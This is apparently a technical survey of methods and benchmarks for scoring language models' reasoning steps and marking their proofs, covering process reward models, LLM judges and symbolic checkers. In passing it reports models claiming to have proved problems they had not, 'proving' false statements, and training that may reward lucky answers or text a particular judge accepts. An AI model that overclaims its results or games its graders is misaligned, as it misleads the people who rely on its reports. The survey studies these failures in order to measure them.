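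The entailment test gives a low score to a conclusion that the premises neither imply nor contradict. This catches unsupported claims but also penalizes leaving out something obvious. Prasad and colleagues offer a looser test that measures how much the premises help a language model produce the conclusion. They acknowledge that their scores still may not suit inferences that rely on a lot of unstated knowledge.

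The contradiction test has the opposite problem, because it compares the conclusion with one earlier statement at a time. Neither "pens cost $3 each" nor "we need 12 pens" contradicts "the total is $33" on its own. Together they do, but the entailment model would have to multiply to detect it. On grade-school problems, ReCEval's correctness scores had a Somers' D of 0.24 with arithmetic errors, compared with 0.44 for the best of ROSCOE's scores. ReCEval suggests using a calculator for the arithmetic.

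The results also depend on how well the program divides a step into claims. When Prasad and colleagues replaced their automatic division with one from the dataset's annotations, the correlation with inserted hallucinations rose from 0.71 to 0.89.

Lee and Hockenmaier doubt that ready-made entailment models are suitable for judging validity. They cite a test on common-sense questions in which one such model judged groundedness well but was more than 10 percentage points behind LLM judges on validity. Entailment models are therefore better for checking a step against a document than for checking an inference.

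### Information gain

A step can be true and follow from the earlier ones without bringing the solution any closer. Information gain measures how much a piece of text helps a model predict the answer:

**Information gain** = log g(a | q, t) − log g′(a | q)

Here *q* is the question, *a* is the answer and *t* is the text being scored. The term g′(a | q) is the probability that a model assigns to the answer given only the question, and g(a | q, t) is the probability given the text as well. If the text raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain with base-2 logarithms is log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.2 = −0.32 + 2.32 = 2 bits, one for each doubling of the probability.

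When a single step is scored, both terms also include all the earlier steps. If the next step leaves the probability at 0.8, its gain is zero. If the step after that lowers the probability to 0.1, that step's gain is −3 bits.

The answer *a* can be the correct answer or the model's final answer. Prasad and colleagues use the model's answer, so they don't need an answer key. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) uses the correct answer and reports that steps with low gain tend to be the ones human labellers marked wrong in PRM800K.

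In the pen problem, the sign of a step's gain can depend on which answer is used to measure it. Suppose a model writes "12 × 3 = 33", then "25% of 33 is 8.25", and ends with $24.75. The second step makes $24.75 more likely and the correct answer, $27, less likely, so its gain is probably positive for the model's answer and negative for the correct one. The lucky miscalculation in the original trace, "25% of 33 is 6", could have a positive gain whichever answer is used.

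For questions with a fixed list of possible answers, *STEP* (2026) estimates whether a model's final answer is right, rather than whether each step is. It cuts the finished trace after each step and calculates the probability of the final answer at that point, without generating new text. It bases its estimate on the resulting series of probabilities.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) measures how each step changes the perplexity of the true answer, which falls as that answer becomes more probable, and averages the change over all steps. In one of its medical examples, every step contains correct medical knowledge, but the model overlooks a more suitable treatment and gets the answer wrong. Checking the facts in each step separately would miss this error.

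Scoring methods that don't use an answer key can rate a step highly because it made the model more confident, even if the model became more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives each of four options a probability of 25%. After one more step, it gives a wrong option 85% and the other three 5% each. The entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, has fallen from 2 bits to 0.85, but the probability of the correct answer has also fallen, from 25% to 5%.

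In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens in 16 models. For each trace, they calculated the correlation between the model's uncertainty and how improbable it considered the correct answer. A positive correlation means that the correct answer usually became more likely as the model became more certain. On grade-school problems, the average correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was −0.32 before it was trained to follow instructions and 0.76 afterwards.

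Training doesn't always solve the problem. A small model based on DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.80 on the grade-school problems but −0.77 on competition algebra. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute results like this to problems that are too hard for the model. On such problems, growing confidence can mean that the model is settling on a wrong answer.

A model's uncertainty about the next word is even less useful for judging a single step than its uncertainty about the answer. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a drop in next-word uncertainty separated correct steps from first errors no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.53. How this uncertainty changed over a whole trace was more informative, since it generally ended lower in correct traces.

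A good step can have a low gain. In ReCEval's tests, only 73% of human-written solutions had a positive gain at every step, although 92% did when the researchers added up the gains over every three consecutive steps. Gain also depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. If that model already gives the answer a probability of 0.95 from the question alone, a perfect solution can gain only 0.07 bits in total.

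### Process reward models

A process reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score for each step. The meaning of the score depends on the training labels, which people assigned in PRM800K.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labellers with an automatic procedure. Such methods label a step by its utility, measured as the share of sampled continuations that reach the correct answer. If 6 of 8 continuations from a step in the pen problem end with $27, the step's label is 0.75. They can also label a step 1 if at least one continuation succeeds.

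These labels mix the quality of the step with the difficulty of the problem and the model's ability to recover from mistakes. The table gives two invented examples.

| Step | Correct? | Successes before the step | Successes after the step | Label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12 × 3 = 33", which the model usually notices and corrects | no | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| A good first step on an Olympiad problem | yes | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +0.125 |

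The wrong step gets a label three times as high as the right one. If one success is enough for a label of 1, both steps get a 1. Scoring each step by the change in success rate ranks them correctly, because it compares the success rate after the step with the rate before it.

A change in the success rate is hard to measure with only eight continuations per step. If the true rate is 1 in 8, all eight will fail about a third of the time. More continuations would help, but eight per step already means 80 for a ten-step solution.

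A continuation can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier report that 51.8% of solutions with a right answer in ProcessBench's Olympiad-level Omni-MATH set contain an error. So on hard problems, a successful continuation is weak evidence that the step before it was correct.

Even so, the labels can improve answers. Reinforcement learning with *Math-Shepherd* raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B on competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%. Using the PRM to choose among the trained model's solutions raised it further, to 43.5%. These figures measure only final-answer accuracy, so they don't show whether the steps also improved.

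Alibaba's Qwen team compared the two kinds of label in 2025. Lee and Hockenmaier report that PRMs trained on labels from continuations were much worse at finding the errors in ProcessBench than PRMs built on the same model but trained on judgements of correctness. The Qwen team got a strong PRM by keeping only training examples that did well on both the continuation test and an LLM judge's assessment. The team's results also suggest testing a PRM both on finding errors and on choosing solutions with right answers, since it can be good at one and poor at the other.

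Sampling continuations is often impossible for agents, because there is no way to go back and try again after sending an email or deleting a file. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, avoid it by comparing two versions of the same model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after:

**Progress advantage** = β × log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

Here *s* is everything in the run so far, *a* is the next token (a word or part of a word), π is the trained model, π_ref is the earlier version and β is a positive constant. The log ratio in base 2 is +2 if training raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, and −2 if training lowered it from 0.4 to 0.1. Adding or averaging the tokens' values gives a score for the whole action.

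The idea is that reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Oh and colleagues prove that, if training has found the best possible model for its objective, the formula gives an action's "advantage", which is how much better it is than the average action in the same situation. Like the last column of the table, the advantage distinguishes a poor action from a difficult situation.

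Real training doesn't reach that ideal, so the score is an approximation. It also depends on which earlier version is used. The score mostly reflects general changes in style if the two versions are too different, and there is little to measure if they are too similar. Most developers don't release intermediate versions of their models, which limits who can use the method. The score also reflects whatever the training rewarded, so if a model was rewarded for lucky answers, the steps that produced them may get high scores.

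### LLM judges and generative verifiers

An LLM judge gets its criteria from a prompt, so it can assess any of the four criteria for a step without special training. Lee and Hockenmaier describe three formats:

- **Whole trace:** the judge decides whether the trace is correct. This takes one request, but the verdict on the pen trace would be "wrong" with no indication of where.
- **First error:** the judge reads the whole trace and names the earliest wrong step, which is step 1 in the pen trace.
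- **One step at a time:** the judge sees the question, the earlier steps and the step to assess. A ten-step trace takes ten requests.

Judging one step at a time gives the most detail, but the prompt has to include a rule for whether a step counts as wrong when its only error comes from an earlier step. The judge also can't see whether the model corrects a mistake later.

A judge may also receive a reference, either the final answer or a worked solution. The final answer would not help the judge find the errors in the pen trace, because the trace ends with the correct $27. A worked solution containing 36 and 9 would reveal both miscalculations, but the prompt should make clear that other valid methods are acceptable.

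*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* tested whether knowing the correct final answer helps models find faulty steps. Four models looked for three types of fault in PRMBench, with and without the answer. Having the answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and fault type, and the difference in the other was very small.

The wording of the prompt can matter much more. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) used two prompts from earlier research to have GPT-5 look for wrong sentences in the same 13 traces. GPT-5 found an average of 66% of them with one prompt and 4% with the other. The researchers had adapted the less successful prompt from one for judging longer sections to one for judging single sentences. A prompt that works for one size of step may therefore need to be tested again on another.

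A judge that is good at assessing one criterion may be poor at assessing another. In the results that Lee and Hockenmaier reviewed, judges that did better on validity also tended to do better on coherence, but performance on validity was only weakly related to performance on groundedness. A judge that reliably detects when a step contradicts a document therefore still needs a separate test on faulty inferences.

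Generative verifiers combine a judge with a PRM. The model first writes an assessment of the step, and a small extra layer then turns the step and the assessment into a score. The score is convenient for ranking solutions, and a person can read the assessment to see what the score was based on. However, a mistake in the assessment can make the score wrong, and writing an assessment takes more computation than producing a score directly.

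### Symbolic checking

A calculator can show that 12 × 3 isn't 33, and symbolic checkers extend this kind of certainty to logical steps. Chen and colleagues built a system that combines a logic solver with a fact-checker:

1. GPT-5 sorts the sentences of a trace and sets aside those with nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach."
2. For each remaining sentence, GPT-5 lists the earlier ones it relies on. Together these links form a premise tree.
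3. A fact-checking tool called Loki searches the web for evidence for or against each claim. The system flags a claim if the evidence conflicts or if there is none.
4. GPT-5 translates each conclusion and its premises into formulas, and then into code for Z3, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of constraints.

In the paper's example, a model has to say how many years passed between the Hubble Space Telescope's launch and 2025. It writes that Hubble launched in 1992 and then calculates 2025 − 1992. The fact-checker should flag the date, since Hubble launched in 1990. The subtraction follows from the date the model gave, so it should pass the logic check.

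The standard way to test whether a conclusion follows is to give the solver the premises together with the opposite of the conclusion. For the first line of the pen trace, the premises are price = 3, number = 12 and total = price × number, and the opposite is total ≠ 33. The solver finds that a total of 36 satisfies all of these, so 33 doesn't follow. If the total in the trace had been 36, the opposite would be total ≠ 36. No value would satisfy both that and the premises, which proves that 36 follows.

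The proof applies only to the formulas, which a language model wrote. If GPT-5 corrects the 33 to 36 while translating, the solver will accept a step that is wrong in the original. If GPT-5 leaves out the price, the solver will reject a correct step. Translation into Lean carries the same risk.

Contradictory premises cause a different problem, because they make the standard test treat every conclusion as proved. Suppose the premises for the last line of the pen trace include both total = price × number and the earlier result, total = 33. No values satisfy both, so the solver finds no solution whatever the conclusion is. A checker can avoid this by first checking that the premises are consistent.

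Chen and colleagues designed their system to flag even small logical leaps and unstated assumptions, because they considered a missed error worse than a false alarm. The system found more of the wrong sentences than GPT-5 did with the better prompt, but a smaller share of its flags were correct.

About 44% of the false alarms were on steps that had inherited an error label from an earlier step. In one trace, the model correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers (totals such as 1 + 2 + 3). The fact-checker found a related but different claim and treated it as a refutation. That mistake led the system to flag 18 steps in a row. The premise tree lets a reader trace all 18 flags back to the same statement and check it once.

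## How often automatic scorers find the errors

Researchers test a scorer on traces whose errors they already know, and count how many it finds. To get these traces, experts can mark the mistakes in solutions that models wrote, but this is slow and becomes unreliable when the problems are hard for the experts too. Researchers can also insert mistakes into correct solutions. This takes little effort, and they know the type and place of every error, but inserted mistakes may not resemble the ones that models make.

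The test measures agreement with the annotators' labels, so a scorer loses marks for finding an error they overlooked. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are ProcessBench F1, the harmonic mean of a scorer's accuracy on flawed and error-free solutions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Right answers with errors in them

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench from four public test sets of math problems: GSM8K (grade school), MATH (competition), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly Olympiad level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote solutions, and the team kept 3,400, half with right final answers and half with wrong ones.

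The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, until three agreed on the first error or agreed that there was none.

Many of the solutions with right answers contained an error, and the share rose steeply with difficulty:

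| Problem set | Right-answer solutions | With an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

A right answer is therefore good evidence of sound reasoning on grade-school problems but almost no evidence of it on Omni-MATH. The pattern wasn't due to any single model. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer errors on the same problems. The team also discarded solutions the annotators couldn't agree on, which could have raised or lowered the percentages.

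### Scores on mathematics

In the original 2024 tests, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 over the four sets, compared with 71.5 for the best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and 61.9 for GPT-4o. PRMs mostly did worse than the better LLM judges. The PRM from *Math-Shepherd*, whose training labels came from sampled continuations, averaged 31.5, and its score fell from 47.9 on GSM8K to 23.8 on Omni-MATH. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels in PRM800K averaged 56.5.

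They blame the continuation labels, partly because some continuations succeed by luck, which makes the labels unreliable, and partly because the labels depend on the model that wrote the continuations, so they may not suit other models' solutions. But the two PRMs also have different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Still, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* supports the same conclusion. In its tests, a PRM trained on automatically generated labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench, and the best overall score came from a PRM with large-scale step-by-step supervision.

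More recent scores are no higher than o1-mini's. In 2026, Sun and colleagues measured 84.4 for Gemini-3.8-flash, 81.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 80.1 for GPT-5.5, all with "thinking" turned on, so that the model reasons at length before giving its verdict. These scores don't show that models stopped improving as checkers, because Sun and colleagues used a different set-up from Zheng and colleagues, and that alone can move a score by several points. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct got 58.0 from Zheng and colleagues, who took a majority vote over eight attempts, and 52.6 from Sun and colleagues, who averaged three runs. Errors in the labels may also limit the top scores. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some error locations may be wrong, especially on the hardest problems. ProcessBench is probably now too noisy to rank the leading models.

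*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. It uses 80 problems from recent Olympiads and similar competitions, with step-by-step solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. More than three quarters of the sample is open-ended, so a checker can't just compare the final answer with one it remembers. Annotators, most with an advanced degree, spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier one, or used a result without properly justifying it.

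By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

GPT-5 was the best of the 29 scorers that Pandit and colleagues tested. It scored 89.5 for deciding whether a whole solution was correct, 85.8 for labelling individual steps, and 69.7 for identifying the first error. It is therefore more reliable for accepting or rejecting solutions than for finding where the reasoning went wrong.

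The wording of the request affected the scores here too. When the researchers asked for a label on every step and took the first step marked wrong as the first error, GPT-5's score for first errors rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. But the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker checker, dropped from 45.2 to 33.6. Labelling each step may make a model check more closely, which helps only if it can recognize mistakes.

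### Science and logic

*LSR-BEN* contains 3,595 solutions in nine subjects: physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning. *LSR-BEN* and the first-error test in *Hard2Verify* use the same task and scoring formula as ProcessBench, so scores can be compared for models tested on all three. The Qwen3 models had thinking turned on.

| Scorer | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | LSR-BEN (average) |
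|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 37.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 26.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | 26.8 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 34.3 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 52.6 | 2.5 | 22.3 |

The first four scorers are within three points of each other on ProcessBench, but they differ by up to 11 points on Hard2Verify and 17 on LSR-BEN, and their ranking changes. A good score on ProcessBench is therefore a poor guide to how a scorer will do on other material.

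Gemini-3.8-flash scored highest on *LSR-BEN* with 64.4, 20 points below its ProcessBench score. Part of the drop may be due to longer solutions rather than the change of subject. Solutions in *LSR-BEN* average 13.7 steps, about twice as many as in ProcessBench, which gives a scorer more chances to name the wrong step.

Training PRMs on subjects beyond mathematics helps to some extent. *VersaPRM*, which was trained this way, scored only 51.5 on ProcessBench, but its 34.1 on *LSR-BEN* beat every other PRM, including Universal-PRM-7B, except the 72B one, which is about nine times its size. A score of 34.1 is still too low for a scorer to be of much use on its own.

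### Reasoning over supplied text

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) tested scorers on questions that come with their own evidence. Two of the four question sources require a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the other two contain logic questions from exams. They call a step "faithful" if the supplied text supports it, which extends groundedness to include whether a deduction from the text is valid.

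Three LLM judges first labelled the steps of 160,000 traces from ten models. The test set consists of 437 traces on which the judges tended to disagree. Pairs of human annotators labelled all 2,044 steps in the test set, and Cohen's kappa between the annotators was 0.82.

In *GRACE*, 49.5% of the traces with at least one ungrounded step still reached the right answer. The 51.8% from Omni-MATH measures the reverse, the share of right answers that contain an error. The *GRACE* rate may be atypical because the researchers chose traces that were hard to judge.

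The best judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro, had an F1 of 81.5 for telling grounded steps from ungrounded ones, followed by GPT-5.4 with 78.5 and the open model Gemma-4-31B with 77.5. This F1 is calculated over individual steps, so it isn't comparable with the first-error scores above. When the judges had to identify the kind of error, Gemini-3.1-Pro's score fell to 72.1 and Gemma-4-31B's to 58.5.

The judges were better at detecting ungrounded steps when the prompt listed possible errors, such as attaching a fact to the wrong person or drawing a conclusion stronger than the premises allow. Without the list, Gemma's F1 dropped from 77.5 to 68.8, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 68.7.

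Pham and colleagues then used step scores in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, once with a reward for the answer alone and once with an added reward from a PRM trained on *GRACE*'s labels. Qwen3.5-27B, acting as a judge, estimated the percentage of grounded steps before and after training.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer reward and PRM |
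|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

With the answer reward alone, the smallest and largest models gave better answers but wrote fewer grounded steps. Adding the PRM reversed the decline. However, Qwen3.5-27B was also one of the three judges that labelled the PRM's training data, so the models may partly have learned to write what this judge accepts. A second judge, Gemma-4-31B, gave similar results, but a Gemma model had also helped label the data.

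The effect on answers is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a judge. Adding the PRM raised the answer score by 0.4 to 3.3 points compared with using the answer reward alone, and it did so for all three models on both groups of questions.

### Which errors are hardest to find

A first-error score doesn't show what kind of mistake a scorer misses. *PRMBench* was designed to show this, using correct solutions from PRM800K into which a language model inserted errors of nine types. The types fall into three dimensions:

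- **Simplicity:** whether a scorer notices redundant steps.
- **Soundness:** whether it notices steps that are logically invalid.
- **Sensitivity:** whether it notices missing conditions and deceptive statements, and copes with problems that have several valid solutions.

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* gives results for four small or older models on 200 items from each dimension. The figures below are for the runs in which the models didn't have the correct final answer.

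| Model | Simplicity: steps / first error | Soundness: steps / first error | Sensitivity: steps / first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 74% / 64% | 84% / 77% | 86% / 59% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 67% / 57% | 70% / 75% | 75% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77% / 50% | 84% / 71% | 84% / 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 71% / 72% | 84% / 71% | 83% / 48% |

The models located 71% to 77% of first errors in the soundness items but only 48% to 59% in the sensitivity items, even though their step accuracy was about the same on both. One likely reason is that an invalid step appears in the text and can be checked, while noticing a missing condition requires knowing that it should be there. A single score for all errors would hide this difference.

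Sun and colleagues found other differences using natural errors. When the first error in a solution was a mistake of outside knowledge, such as an incorrect scientific fact, the four best PRMs missed it 67% of the time, compared with 29% for the four best LLM judges. This may be because three of the four PRMs had no training in science. The LLM judges did worst on calculation errors, missing 36%, but they had thinking turned off and so had little opportunity to redo the arithmetic.

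It is unclear how well a scorer's results on inserted errors predict its results on natural ones. Pandit and colleagues criticize *PRMBench* on this point because a model's own mistakes may look different from those another model inserts on request. ROSCOE's weaker results on natural errors suggest they may be right.

A fair comparison would give the same scorers natural and inserted errors in solutions of similar difficulty. The published results don't allow one. For example, o4-mini is the only model in the table above that Pandit and colleagues also tested, and they used much harder problems. Until someone runs such a test, inserted errors are best used to find which kinds of mistake a scorer overlooks, and natural errors to estimate how many it will overlook in practice.

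### From one criterion to another

Many systems use one scorer for everything, which assumes that a scorer that judges validity well will also judge groundedness or utility well. The published scores that Lee and Hockenmaier compared only partly support this assumption.

They found the weak relationship between validity and groundedness on REVEAL, a test set introduced in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024). REVEAL contains chains of reasoning that answer common-sense questions, and it tests whether a verifier can tell if a chain correctly justifies its answer. It labels separately whether the evidence supports a step and whether the step's logic is correct.

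The strong link between validity and coherence comes from two error types in *PRMBench*, contradictions between steps and missing premises.

For validity and utility, Lee and Hockenmaier compared the scores of process reward models (PRMs) on ProcessBench with how often they picked a solution with the right answer from several candidates. The R² was 0.69, so a linear fit to one measure accounts for 69% of the variation in the other.

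Some of the difference between these correlations may be due to the test material. The two most strongly correlated criteria were both measured on errors inserted into the same mathematical solutions, while the less correlated pair was measured on common-sense questions. A strong correlation also doesn't mean that a scorer is equally good at both criteria. All four models in the *PRMBench* table were much worse at locating sensitivity errors than soundness errors.

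*GRACE* gives a clearer example of a skill that didn't transfer. After training on its labels, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 77 on the questions that combine Wikipedia passages, only 4 points behind GPT-5.4. It averaged 55 on the logic questions, which was 20 points behind. The training data covered both kinds of question, so a small model seems to learn to match claims against a text more easily than to check a deduction.

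### Solving ability and thinking time

Models that are good at solving problems also tend to be good at finding errors in solutions. Pandit and colleagues found that models' ranking on a step-labelling test roughly followed their ability to solve very hard mathematics problems, and suggest that checking steps may require some ability to solve the problems.

But there are clear exceptions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a similar share of correct steps, yet GPT-5 was 17 points better at naming the first error when asked for it directly. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, while the version specialized for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, scored only 45.5. Specialized training may have made the mathematics model worse at following an unfamiliar instruction such as "find the earliest error".

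Pandit and colleagues tested whether checking is easier than solving by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. On nearly every problem, the model labelled a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that a checker may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

The comparison is less favourable to checking than it appears, because a model that approved all its own steps would get the same share on both measures. If 60% of its steps were correct, it would have labelled 60% of them correctly. The result does show that the models caught some of their own errors without raising too many false alarms. Both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini was worst at finding errors in its own work.

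Models usually score steps better when they think more. When Pandit and colleagues raised the thinking effort of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high, its score for labelling steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. The smaller gpt-oss-20B improved from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort attempts by the smaller model made no meaningful difference. They argue that each step needs careful attention in turn, so repeating a hasty reading doesn't help.

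Sun and colleagues tested seven models on *LSR-BEN* with thinking on and off, and all seven had a higher average score with it on. The gain was 8.8 points for GPT-5.5 but only 0.6 for Gemini-3.8-flash. Some models did worse with thinking on for certain kinds of reasoning. Qwen3-4B fell from 19.0 to 5.8 on abductive reasoning, which means working out the cause of an observation, and two of the stronger models did slightly worse on analogies or deduction. Anyone choosing a scorer for a particular task should therefore test it in both modes.

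### The lean towards approval

Weak scorers fail mostly by accepting wrong steps rather than by rejecting correct ones. On *Hard2Verify*, as models' scores fell, the share of wrong steps they caught dropped towards zero and the share of correct steps they accepted rose towards 100%. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's results imply that it caught about 10% of the wrong steps and accepted about 98% of the correct ones.

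Pandit and colleagues also looked at individual mistakes by Seed-OSS-36B. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that two expressions were equal in general after showing it for only one input. The human annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the gap.

Sun and colleagues conclude that scorers in general tend to miss errors, because nearly all of them were less accurate on flawed solutions than on error-free ones. This doesn't follow. A scorer can get a flawed solution wrong by missing the error or by flagging an earlier step, but it can get an error-free one wrong only by raising a false alarm. Their own breakdown of the flawed solutions separates the two failures, with thinking turned off for the LLM judges:

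| Scorer | Flagged too early | Passed the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Four best PRMs (average) | 22.7% | 52.7% |
| Four best LLM judges (average) | 28.6% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.7% | 18.1% |

The PRMs lean towards approval, but the LLM judges on average don't, and GPT-5.5 leans towards reporting errors. GPT-5.5 reported an error in 25% to 44% of the error-free solutions, depending on the subject. Sun and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with LLM judges because their weaknesses are complementary.

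Phan and colleagues reduced the lean without retraining the model. They recorded the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) when it silently recovered from an inserted error and when it answered normally after correct reasoning. They call the average difference between the two a critique vector. Adding this vector to the activations while a model checked a solution made the model more likely to report an error, and subtracting it made the model less likely to do so.

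On ProcessBench, adding the vector improved accuracy on flawed solutions by about 5% for all four models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters. On BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of flawed traces from a range of logical tasks, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on flawed traces rose from 52% to 56%. Qwen3-4B also wrongly rejected a few more correct solutions, but overall F1 still tended to rise. The method needs access to a model's internal activations, so outside researchers can't use it on models that companies offer only through an online service.

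## Marking mathematical proofs

In spring 2025, the leading models did about as well as top human competitors on mathematics contests that ask only for a number. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which require full proofs. Four experts with experience at or near national-team level marked the solutions, with two experts marking each problem. The best model, the May version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the eleven scored below 5%.

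The experts also recorded the first mistake in each solution. Most were logical errors, such as unjustified leaps, and few were calculation errors. Some models checked a pattern for small numbers and generalized it without proof, which is often good enough when only the answer counts. In one solution, QwQ correctly derived that the answer was all even numbers but gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer. Almost every attempt also included a claim to have solved the problem. The only exceptions the experts noted were two attempts by o3.

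### Answers and proofs in 2026

A year later, the strongest models had closed the gap. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for several kinds of task from MathArena, a platform that researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT use to test models on mathematics. The last column of the table comes from a test in which the model has to avoid "proving" a false statement.

| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements not "proved" |
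|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

The two OpenAI models scored higher on proofs than on final answers. This doesn't show that proofs are easier for them, because the final-answer figures include Apex, a set of problems chosen because every model tested in August 2025 had failed them. On two ordinary final-answer contests, GPT-5.5 scored 97%, about the same as on the USAMO. The other models still scored lower on proofs, by as much as 31 points for Claude Opus 4.6. That model ranks ahead of DeepSeek-v4-Pro on final answers but well behind it on proofs. However, the USAMO has only six problems, and MathArena warns against using such small contests to rank models.

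MathArena also submitted proofs to the official jury of the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, in December 2025. A DeepSeek model with extra software for writing proofs scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

The test with false statements uses results from the abstracts of recent research papers. The researchers alter a result to make it false, for example by reversing an implication, and ask the model to prove it. The model passes if it objects or says that it can't find a proof. GPT-5.4, which earned 95% of the marks on the USAMO, claimed to prove 62% of these false statements. A model that is very good at proving true statements can therefore still be unreliable when it claims to have proved something. GPT-5.5 did much better but still failed on 28%.

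### Marks out of seven

Markers of Olympiad proofs score each proof from 0 to 7. They usually work with a reference solution, which is a complete proof, and a marking scheme, which assigns points to the stages of the argument. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes the scheme for a USAMO 2025 problem, which is to prove that a certain kind of polynomial must have a root that isn't a real number. The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and reaches a contradiction in four stages.

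| Stage | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to a simpler case | 1 |
| Remove one root at a time to get *n* smaller polynomials, each with a zero coefficient. The zero can be in only *n* − 2 places, so two of the polynomials have it in the same place | 2 |
| Show that an even smaller polynomial then has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial can't have all its roots real and distinct | 2 |

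A proof that stops after the second stage gets at most 3 points. A flaw in the last stage limits the mark to 5, and a missing justification for the first stage limits it to 6. Naming the right theorems without using them earns nothing. This problem has no final answer to check, and marking proofs only as correct or incorrect would give a proof worth 5 points the same mark as a blank page.

Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write marking schemes from reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be good. The experts were told to use the schemes as guides, not checklists, because a valid proof may take a different route from the reference. The resulting dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 marked proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. Of these proofs, 41% were marked by more than one expert, and the experts' marks were within a point of each other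 87.5% of the time.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements alike, which suits right-or-wrong labels but not marks, since the difference between 0 and 7 matters far more than the difference between 6 and 7. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size:

**QWK** = 1 − (average squared difference between the two markers) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

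Comparing every mark from one marker with every mark from the other, regardless of proof, gives the chance figure. A QWK of 1 means identical marks, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, an expert and two automatic graders mark the same four proofs.

| Marker | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Proof 4 | Squared difference | By chance | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
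| Expert | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | | | |
| Grader A | 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 1.25 | 15.5 | 0.92 |
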